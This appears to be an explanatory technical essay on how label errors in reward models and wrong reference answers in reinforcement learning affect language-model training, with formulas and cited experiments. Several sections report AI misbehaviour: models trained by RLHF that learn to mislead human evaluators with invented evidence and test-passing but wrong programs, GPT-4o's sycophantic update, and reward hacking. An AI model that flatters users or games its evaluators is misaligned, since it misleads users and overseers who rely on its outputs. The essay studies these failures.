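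OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts, 2.4 per cent of the release, but this figure isn't an error rate, because some of the changes were minor and a day was probably too short for anyone to read all 722 papers closely. The Lean-verified results aren't representative of the rest either, since some areas of mathematics are easier to formalise than others. A better estimate would come from trying to formalise a random sample of the unverified results, following the written arguments step by step, and recording how many needed a repair.

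## How label quality enters a learned reward model

Software tests and formal proofs can't determine which of two polite replies is more helpful, so developers rely on a reward model for tasks like this. The model fits the labels as a whole and can't check any single one. Random mistakes in the labels mostly weaken what it learns, while mistakes that consistently favour one kind of output teach it to overrate that kind of output.

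### Random mistakes shrink score differences

Suppose labellers prefer output A to output B 88 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2. In a fraction $e$ of cases, however, the labeller clicks the wrong button, whichever output she prefers. If $p$ is the true preference rate for A, the rate in the data is:

$$p_{\text{data}} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

If a fraction $p$ of people prefer A to B, and each person clicks the wrong option with probability $e$, the share of labels favoring A is $p(1-e) + (1-p)e$. The first term covers people who prefer A and record it, and the second covers people who prefer B and click A by mistake. If $p$ is 0.88 and $e$ is 0.2, the share of labels favoring A falls from 0.88 to 0.73. The reward model learns the log odds of that share, so the learned reward difference between A and B shrinks from 2 to about 0.99.

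The same formula can also take this form:

$$p_{\text{data}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When $e$ is below one half, the factor $1-2e$ is positive and the better-liked output keeps the higher score. At one half the labels contain no information, and above one half the ranking reverses.

| True score difference | True preference rate | Rate with a fifth of labels flipped | Learned difference |
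|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.80 | 1.38 |

Large differences shrink the most, because A can never win more than 80 per cent of the recorded comparisons, however good it is. This uneven shrinkage also makes the data inconsistent. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, A should beat C by 4, but the flipped labels would give differences of 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32. No three scores can match all of those, so the reward model fits all three only approximately.

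If labelers make random mistakes at rate $e$, a developer also needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels to identify the better-liked output in a close pair. That is 2.8 times as many when $e$ is 0.2, and 25 times as many when it is 0.4.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how random labeling mistakes affect a reward model. They used NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 comparisons, which are labeled on a scale from −3 to 3, and replaced some of the labels with random values from that scale. They then trained a reward model on the altered data and measured its accuracy on two benchmarks.

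| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| All | 53.2% | 45.2% |

A random replacement reverses a preference three times in seven, because it may also keep the original direction or be a tie. Replacing half the labels therefore reverses about 21 per cent of them, close to the example above. Even with three quarters replaced, more labels have the correct direction than the reversed one, and the reward model still scored well above chance on RewardBench.

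In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one step up or down the scale. Moving every label gave a RewardBench score of 84.6 per cent, while moving three quarters of them gave 80.8. Moving more labels gave the better score, so gaps of about 4 points may be due to chance, including the drop at 25 per cent in the table. The researchers call these shifts systematic, but each label was equally likely to move up or down, so the test doesn't cover labellers who consistently favour one kind of output.

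The derivation also assumes that $e$ is the same for every pair. If labellers make mistakes on 10 per cent of chat pairs and 40 per cent of code pairs, a true difference of 2 becomes 1.42 for chat and only 0.31 for code. The better program still scores higher, but the reward model gives the language model a much weaker incentive to write it.

### Using quality tiers in the loss

Developers who know that some labels are weaker than others can use this during training. In the table below, $d$ is the score of the chosen output minus the score of the rejected one. The last column shows how strongly one label pushes the two scores further apart when $d$ is already 2.

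| Method | Loss for one pair | Example setting | Push at $d = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | $-\log \sigma(d)$ | None | 0.12 |
| Drop weak pairs | $0$ below a cut-off | Weak pair | 0 |
| Weight by tier | $-w \log \sigma(d)$ | $w = 0.5$ | 0.06 |
| Soften the label | $-q \log \sigma(d) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-d)$ | $q = 0.95$ | 0.07 |
| Require a margin | $-\log \sigma(d - m)$ | $m = 3$ | 0.73 |
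| Scale by strength | $-s \log \sigma(d)$ | $s = 3$ | 0.36 |

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA applied its usual filter against wide disagreement, then removed the 22 per cent of samples whose average rating rounded to 0. Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw labels to 0.878, but only 7,118 pairs remained.

Results from *Llama 2* suggest that a reward model learns little from close pairs. Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with labellers on 80.7 per cent of the pairs they had marked "significantly better", but on only 54.7 per cent of those marked "negligibly better" or unsure. These labels could be nearly random, in which case it makes sense to drop the pairs. But people could also be noticing small differences that the reward model misses, and dropping the pairs would then discard useful information.

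**Weighting and scaling.** NVIDIA's scaled loss weights each pair by strength of preference: 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A weight of 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times. If 70 people find A slightly better and 30 find B much better, the ordinary loss favours A by 70 to 30, while the scaled loss favours B by 90 to 70. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether different labellers mean the same thing by "much better". Scale AI's firm ratings and Translated's cautious ones suggest that they may not.

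Most pairs have one final label, and the ordinary loss keeps falling however large the score difference becomes. A softened label replaces certainty with a probability below 1, so the loss is lowest at a finite difference. One scheme that Afsharrad and colleagues tested assigns the four levels of preference probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, which correspond to differences of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. These probabilities are guesses, and the scheme doesn't require evidence that 85 per cent of people would agree with a "better" label.

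Softening doesn't undo random mistakes. It shrinks differences that flipped labels have already shrunk. A developer with a good estimate of $e$ could put the mistakes into the formula instead:

$$-\log\big[(1-e)\,\sigma(d) + e\,\sigma(-d)\big]$$

If A wins 73 per cent of comparisons and $e$ is 0.2, this loss is lowest on average when the difference is 2, the true value. But the loss needs an accurate $e$. If a developer assumed 0.3, the predicted win rate could not exceed 70 per cent, and training would push the difference towards infinity to get as close as possible to 73 per cent. The methods for estimating labellers' reliability could supply a value for $e$, but only for random mistakes.

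**Margins.** Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference, with a larger margin for stronger preferences. With a margin of 3, a difference of 2 is still too small, so training keeps pushing the two scores strongly apart. *Llama 2* reports that margins improved accuracy mainly on pairs with a clear difference. Average accuracy was almost the same with small margins (63.0 per cent) as with large ones (62.9 per cent). Margins also drove the scores towards two extremes, and larger margins did so more. Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change in the scores.

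### Which loss works best

NVIDIA compared three of these losses on the same data, starting from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It repeated the comparison starting from a model it had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

| Loss | RewardBench, from the Llama model | RewardBench, from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

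The ratings model alone scored 93.0, so only the scaled loss improved on it. Wang and colleagues think scaling best uses the information about strength. The advantage nearly vanished when they used matching versions of the three losses to train language models directly on the comparisons. On Arena Hard, a chat benchmark, the models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points.

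The 2026 experiments by Afsharrad and colleagues give less support to any single formula. They trained three smaller models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested each on two benchmarks, for twelve comparisons. Scaling had a better average than margins or softened labels in five comparisons, while margins were the best of the three in four and softened labels in three. Margins beat scaling on RewardBench by 80.2 to 75.7 per cent with the Llama model trained on HelpSteer2, but scaling won by 80.0 to 74.9 with the Mistral model trained on the same data.

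Afsharrad and colleagues object that all three methods need numbers that developers choose by intuition. Their alternative learns cut-offs between the levels of preference along with the scores. For a label whose level lies between cut-offs $a$ and $b$, the probability is:

$$P(\text{label}) = \sigma(b - d) - \sigma(a - d)$$

Here $d$ is the score of one fixed output minus the score of the other, so it is negative when the other output scores higher. If "better" covers differences from 1 to 2, a pair with a difference of 1.5 gets that label with a probability of 0.24, and otherwise gets a weaker or stronger one. The version with the same cut-offs in both directions had the best average of any method in seven of the twelve comparisons.

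They also report that, compared with the ordinary loss, this method reduced the number of errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282 and the average size of an error by 87 per cent. The drop in the number of errors is more convincing, because the size of an error depends on the scale of the scores, and the new method includes a penalty that keeps that scale small. Multiplying all the scores by 0.13 would shrink every error by 87 per cent without changing any ranking.

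The choice of data can matter far more than the choice of loss. In an earlier experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on each of four datasets. It scored 88.8 on RewardBench with HelpSteer2, 79.1 with Open Assistant, 73.9 with HH-RLHF and 66.1 with the first HelpSteer. The datasets also differ in their prompts and outputs, so the differences in score can't all be attributed to better labels. On RewardBench's optional collection of older test sets, the HelpSteer2 model scored lowest of the four, at 66.5 compared with 68.8 for HH-RLHF.

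### Why systematic mistakes are worse

None of these losses can correct a preference that most labellers share for the wrong reason. If response A is 1 point worse than response B but longer, and labellers' liking for length is worth 2 points, they will choose A as if it were 1 point better, or 73 per cent of the time. The standard error of that rate is about 4 percentage points with 100 labels and 0.4 with 10,000, so the extra data makes the estimate more precise, but the reward model still wrongly ranks A above B.

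Developers can turn some biases into random error. In NVIDIA's data, labellers preferred the second response in 41.6 per cent of tasks and the first in 36.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may favour what they read last, or that stronger models wrote more of the second responses. If reading order is the cause, showing the outputs in random order makes the bias equally likely to favour either one. Random ordering can't do this for a length bias, because length is a property of the output itself.

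Lambert lists several biases that pass from labels to models, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting and answers that begin well. He considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and correct than sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth. Labelling instructions often don't mention sycophancy, and a labeller who likes being agreed with may not notice that this affected her choice.

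Reinforcement learning then amplifies the bias, because it searches for whatever scores well. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$, the model that best satisfies the training objective gives an output $y$ this probability:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a bad habit appears in 1 per cent of outputs and the reward model overrates those outputs by 1 point, with all outputs otherwise equal, the habit ends up in about 7 per cent of outputs when $\beta$ is 0.5 and in more than 99 per cent when $\beta$ is 0.1. *Llama 2* gives $\beta$ values of 0.01 and 0.005, but Meta rescaled the scores and stopped after 200 to 400 rounds, so its models would not have reached this limit.

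A change in the outputs after training isn't always a sign of bias. When NVIDIA trained a Llama model against its best reward model, the Llama model's average answer grew from about 1,730 to 2,200 characters. Its score on a benchmark that corrects for length also rose, from 38.1 to 57.6, which suggests that much of the extra text was useful. But GPT-4-Turbo graded the benchmark, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be able to judge answers from such strong models.

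### Learning to convince the evaluator

A systematic mistake is easy to correct once somebody notices it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can make mistakes harder to notice.

The team used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The team trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One was trained to predict people's judgements of such arguments, and the other was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

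The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. They had three minutes for each question or ten minutes for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

After training, evaluators' approval rate rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points for answers to questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points for programs. The share of correct outputs barely changed.

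| Task and reward | Wrong judgements, before | Wrong judgements, after | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes for questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't started putting in less effort.

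The untrained model's errors were often easy to spot, for example when it started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the full set, but programs from that model usually failed the evaluator's first test.

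Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, not the training method, caused the problem.

The experiment used small models, with about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time or better tools might have caught more errors. The programming result also concerns a weak set of tests more than a learned reward model. A program that passed only the two easiest tests received the full reward, so passing the other tests did not increase it.

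In the later rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, scores rose while answers got worse, which supports the general explanation. But the evaluators were models, so the experiments didn't repeat the test with people.

### GPT-4o and user ratings

A systematic bias of this kind reached ChatGPT's users on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what it thought had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

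OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

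A made-up example shows how adding a user signal can change which answer wins, even if the main signal's scores stay the same. Someone asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 2 on the main signal and 0 on the user signal, while a flattering answer scores 1 and 2. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the honest answer wins by 1.6 to 1.2. If its share falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 1.4 to 1.2. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

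The ratings may not have been the main cause. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It called this an early assessment and published no comparison of models trained with and without the user ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

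The checks before release had a related weakness. Results from OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. A model that has learned to please users will tend to do well in a trial that measures whether they like it. Screening out careless users wouldn't have solved this, because attentive users can also enjoy flattery.

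### An audit by reward models

If many labellers share a bias, a developer needs an outside standard to find it. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used a committee of eight reward models, which they call "gold", and counted how many agreed with each human label in HH-RLHF, the dataset behind Anthropic's 2022 assistant.

| Reward models that agreed with the human label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
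|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

For more than a quarter of the labels, fewer than half of the committee's eight reward models agreed with the label. Some of these labels are plainly wrong. When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the labeller chose an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that recommended a bed and toys. All eight models scored the answer with the bed and toys higher.

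Three people then judged 160 pairs, 40 from each row of the table, and explained their decisions. They could also rate both outputs as good or both as bad. Where no reward model supported the original label and most of these judges also rejected it, the label was a clear mistake in 64 per cent of pairs. Disagreements over harmlessness pairs with partial support often arose because both outputs were bad and the original labellers had no way to say so. Other disagreements came from differences in taste, or over whether a direct answer is better than a follow-up question.

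A label that the committee of eight reward models rejects is not always an error, and the committee's standard is partly circular. Yeh and colleagues selected the models for their high scores on RewardBench, where GPT-4 set the answers to some of the harder chat questions. Wang and colleagues also list three of the committee's model families, ArmoRM, Starling and Eurus, among reward models trained on data that GPT-4 generated.

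This kind of shared origin can affect scores. Wang and colleagues compared NVIDIA's best reward model with a Skywork AI model trained partly on GPT-4's judgements. NVIDIA's model was at most 2.2 points behind on the hard chat questions where people had set the answers, but 10.8 to 19.2 points behind on those where GPT-4 had set them.

The votes of eight reward models may be worth far fewer than eight independent votes. If each model wrongly rejected 20 per cent of sound labels, independently of the others, all eight would reject about three sound labels in a million. If they all made the same mistakes, they would all reject 20 per cent. The real committee is somewhere in between, since its members often disagreed.

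Yeh and colleagues then cleaned the dataset. They reversed the labels that no reward model supported and removed the harmlessness pairs supported by only one to three. A language model trained on the cleaned data beat or tied one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts. GPT-4o was the judge, so this result may partly reflect that the cleaning moved the data closer to GPT-4's preferences.

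They also report that accuracy in predicting preferences rose from 72 to 83 per cent. But they tested each model on the test set from its own version of the data, and the cleaning had made one of those sets easier by removing or reversing labels to which reward models assigned low probability.

Their suggestion for new projects avoids most of this circularity. When every reward model disagrees with a label, the developer has a person re-check the pair and decide which response is better. This would mean re-checking roughly 12,000 of the 166,000 or so pairs in HH-RLHF. At the 50 cents that Skywork AI's researchers assumed for a gold label, that would cost about $6,000. This method would still miss any mistake that the labeller shared with even one reward model.

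## What wrong reference answers do to reinforcement learning

A reward model learns from thousands of labels, so a single wrong label changes it very little. But in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), one reference answer decides the reward for every response the model writes to that question. Researchers disagree about how much harm wrong reference answers do. Some report large gains from training on answers that are nearly all wrong, while others report serious losses from ordinary human mistakes.

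### A group of four answers

The usual algorithm, GRPO (short for group relative policy optimisation), normalises the rewards within a group of answers to the same question. For an answer with a reward $R_i$ of 1 or 0, the result is called its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, and the model answers it four times, with 12, 12, 9 and 15.

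| Model's answer | Advantage if the key is 12 | Advantage if the key is 9 | Advantage if the key is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | +1 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 12 | +1 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | +1.73 | 0 |
| 15 | −1 | −0.58 | 0 |

If the key is 9, training discourages the two correct answers of 12. It also encourages the 9 more strongly than it would have encouraged either 12 under the correct key, because only one answer passes. A lone passing answer in a group of $G$ has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 1.73 in a group of four and 3.87 in a group of 16. If the key is 20, no answer passes, so the model learns nothing from the question.

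Yang and colleagues call a wrong label active if the model can produce it, like the 9, and inactive if it can't, like the 20. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 800 mathematics problems with different shares of wrong labels. Before training, the model averaged 24.8 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks. Its average still rose to 36.2 per cent when 90 per cent of the labels were wrong but inactive, but fell to 21.7 per cent when the same share were wrong and active.

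### Gains from wrong answers

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with several kinds of reward. For one, they used the model's own incorrect answers as the reference answers. They then tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
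| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Using the requested format | 13.8 |

The gain from random rewards is the strangest result, because they contain no information about the answer. The flawed rewards often failed to help models from other families, so the explanation probably involves something Qwen2.5-Math could already do.

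The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far an update can change the probability of each word, typically to 20 per cent in either direction. Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes from random rewards should cancel on average, but the limit affects rare and common words differently. A word with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024, and beyond that the algorithm applies only downward pushes. A word with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit, which would be 1.08. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, so its score will rise if that habit leads to right answers more often than its other habits do.

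*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, describes two rival explanations for the gains from random rewards. One is that the model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination because MATH's training and validation sets are so similar.

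The other explanation is that strong models of any family gain from random rewards, and that the clipping effect is too small to matter. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the input also matters. Its researchers trained models with coin-toss rewards on strings of random symbols, and the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem preceded them. They suggest that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

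Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to how such studies measure gains. They argue that the trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt. If the untrained model scores badly because its prompt is poor, a large gain may mean only that training taught it to format its answers.

### Zhu and Kang's reply

Zhu and Kang re-examined the supposedly wrong answers from *Spurious Rewards*. They sampled 20, found that 8 were correct, and then checked the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, and a program compared the answer being checked with that list. GPT-5 then looked for matches the program had missed because of formatting differences. Zhu and Kang read 100 of GPT-5's decisions, added the mistakes they found to its instructions, and repeated the check on a new sample. The final 100 contained no mistakes, which suggests an error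 rate of at most about 3 per cent.

Filtering removed 16.4 per cent of the items, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong reference answers. An overly strict filter was safe because mistakenly dropping a wrong answer shrinks the set without adding any right ones.

Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with a group size of 16. On MATH-500, the model trained on wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower than one trained on correct answers. On the American mathematics competitions AIME and AMC, it scored 10.0 and 8.5 points lower. It also did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box.

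Random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 did even more damage as reference answers. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. One possible reason is that the model would rarely produce the number in the key, so a chance match is usually the only one in its group, and GRPO gives it the largest possible advantage.

Zhu and Kang conclude that the hidden right answers invalidate the earlier claims of robustness, but judging by their own figures, these answers seem to explain only part of the difference between the two results. When they mixed right and wrong answers, the score fell by 1.5 points with 10 per cent wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. If the drop grows steadily in between, having 16.4 per cent right answers would raise the score by only about 1.5 points. On MATH-500, however, wrong answers lowered the score by 5.0 points in Shao and colleagues' experiment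 and by 9.0 in Zhu and Kang's. Other differences in training or testing may account for the rest, or the first few right answers may help more than later ones. Zhu and Kang's reply also doesn't explain the gain from random rewards, which never used reference answers.

The comparison with the boxed-answer reward is more convincing. If rewarding wrong answers improves a model no more than rewarding it for putting its answer in a box, the gains in *Spurious Rewards* are poor evidence that the model learned to reason from the wrong answers.

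Zhu and Kang also found that the model earned 149 per cent more reward from the wrong answers than from the correct ones, because the wrong answers were its own and it could easily produce them again. Its solutions to AIME problems averaged 1,343 tokens (words or parts of words) after training on correct answers and 932 after training on wrong ones. When given several attempts at each problem, the model trained on wrong answers scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model. Training had made its existing mistakes more likely and left it with fewer alternatives.

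All of these mathematics results come from one base model, whose family responds most unusually to flawed rewards. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tests more models with a similar kind of error, replacing reference answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent of the answers wrong. Llama models got worse once half or more were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph problems. In mathematics, Llama models learned the wrong answers almost as quickly as the right ones.

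These findings can be compatible with Zhu and Kang's, because a model can improve on its starting point and still do worse than it would have with correct answers. A developer deciding whether to pay for corrections needs to compare the model with one trained on correct answers.

### Errors in a real dataset

The errors in these experiments came from models or random numbers, so Zhu and Kang also tested human mistakes. They used BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. The verifier runs the model's query and the stored query, then compares the results. For example, a question might ask how many customers bought something last year, while the stored query counts purchases. If some customers bought more than once, the verifier rejects a correct query and accepts one with the same mistake.

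The researchers drew 600 items at random from BIRD's training set. One researcher proposed corrections where they were needed, another checked them, and a third helped resolve the two disagreements. They corrected 372 items, or 62 per cent.

They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original items and on the corrected ones, and tested them on 498 BIRD questions, 161 of which another group, Arcwise, had corrected. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original items than after training on the corrected ones. The corrected set was slightly smaller (588 items), so the advantage didn't come from having more data.

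This is the best evidence so far that ordinary mistakes matter, because the errors were real and all five models did worse. It doesn't show how much a lower error rate would hurt performance, and few datasets are likely to need corrections to 62 per cent of their items. Consistency may also have contributed to the difference, because a small team that corrects every item will tend to interpret ambiguous questions the same way. That could make the data easier to learn from even where the original answer was defensible.

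### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a verifier makes mistakes, it may be possible to adjust the reward instead of the data. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. Let $a$ be the share of wrong answers that pass and $r$ the share of right answers that fail. Their backward correction replaces the observed reward $R$ with:

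$$\hat{R} = \frac{R - a}{1 - a - r}$$

When $a$ is 0.1 and $r$ is 0.2, an observed reward of 1 becomes about 1.29 and an observed reward of 0 becomes about −0.14. A right answer passes 80 per cent of the time, so its average corrected reward is $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14$, or 1. A wrong answer passes 10 per cent of the time and averages 0, so both averages match the rewards that a perfect verifier would give.

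GRPO's standardisation cancels this correction. If the observed rewards in a group of four are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The corrected rewards are 1.29, 1.29, −0.14 and −0.14, with a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1. Subtracting the mean removes any constant the correction adds, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any positive factor it multiplies by.

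Cai and colleagues point this out and avoid it by leaving out the group's standard deviation. They subtract the average corrected reward of the other answers in the group from each corrected reward, then divide by a scale that stays fixed or changes slowly. But the subtraction still removes the constant, so every result is $1/0.7$, or about 1.43, times what the uncorrected rewards would give. For the first answer in the example, it is 0.95 instead of 0.67. In this form, the backward correction therefore only increases the weight of the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A developer could get much the same effect by changing a setting.

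Their forward correction needs only $r$. It gives each passing answer a weight of $r$ and each failing answer a weight of $r - 1$, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. Right answers then have an average weight of 0 and wrong ones −0.7, which shifts probability towards the right answers. Cai and colleagues don't subtract the group's average, since that would turn the method back into training on the uncorrected rewards. They acknowledge that, in theory, adding a constant to every weight doesn't change the average update. The choice of $r$ can still matter in practice, because groups are small and clipping treats positive and negative weights differently.

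In tests on four small models, training with the forward correction and a rule-based checker raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over training with the checker alone, averaged over six benchmarks. During training, a language model re-checked a sample of the answers the checker had rejected to estimate $r$.

In a harder test, the false-reject rate was 5 per cent for some answer formats and 45 per cent for others. The model averaged 17.6 per cent without correction, 31.2 per cent with the backward correction and 31.9 per cent with the forward one. Multiplying rewards by a constant alone is unlikely to produce such a large gain, so much of it may come from leaving out the standard deviation. Training with uncorrected rewards and no standardisation would show how much the error rates contributed.

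Zhu and Kang found no consistent benefit from applying the forward correction to wrong reference answers, even when they supplied the true share of errors. According to their appendix, all the algorithms in the mathematics experiments calculated advantages as GRPO does. If their program standardised the corrected weights, the correction would have cancelled out, and the experiment would be a poor test of the method as Cai and colleagues intended it. Four other variants of GRPO also failed to help consistently. With half the answers wrong, all five methods scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct answers.

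### A threshold for learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculate how many errors GRPO can tolerate before training makes a model worse. Right answers have an average reward of $1 - r$ and wrong answers have an average reward of $a$. The difference is:

$$J = 1 - r - a$$

After standardisation, the average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $p$ is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then in the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, $p$ changes at the rate:

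$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

When $J$ is positive, however small, $p$ falls towards 0, and when $J$ is negative, $p$ rises towards 1. When $J$ is 0, $p$ has no overall tendency to rise or fall. The title refers to the conclusion that errors change the rate of learning but not the model's fate, as long as $J$ stays above 0. A model that never answers a question correctly can't learn it, because $p$ is then 1 and the formula gives a rate of 0.

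Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with software tests, then reversed some of the results at random. The model solved about 12.8 per cent of new problems before training.

| False accepts | False rejects | $J$ | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
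| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results support the threshold, since accuracy barely changed when $J$ was 0 and collapsed when it was just below 0. They don't confirm that a model with noisy rewards eventually catches up, because training lasted only two passes through the data. Rad and colleagues also switched off the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. With that penalty, their formula gives a different end point for each value of $J$, so errors would affect the final result as well as the speed of learning.

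False accepts did more harm than false rejects at the same value of $J$. The formula may explain this if every problem is assumed to start at the average accuracy. With 70 per cent false rejects, few answers pass at first and $\sigma$ is about 0.19. With 70 per cent false accepts, $\sigma$ is about 0.44, so learning starts less than half as fast as it does with false rejects.

### Errors that belong to the question

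Rad and colleagues reversed each result independently, so when a right answer failed by chance, other right answers to the same question could still pass. But a wrong reference answer fails every right answer to its question, in every group and on every pass through the data.

Suppose 30 per cent of questions have a wrong key. The model answers each question correctly half the time, and on the questions with a wrong key, half of its wrong answers match that key. Overall, 30 per cent of right answers fail and 15 per cent of wrong answers pass, so $J$ is 0.55. If these errors were independent, the model would move towards answering everything correctly. But $J$ is 1 on the questions with a correct key and −0.5 on the others. If the model learned each question separately, it would end up giving the right answer to 70 per cent of them and the key's wrong answer to the rest.

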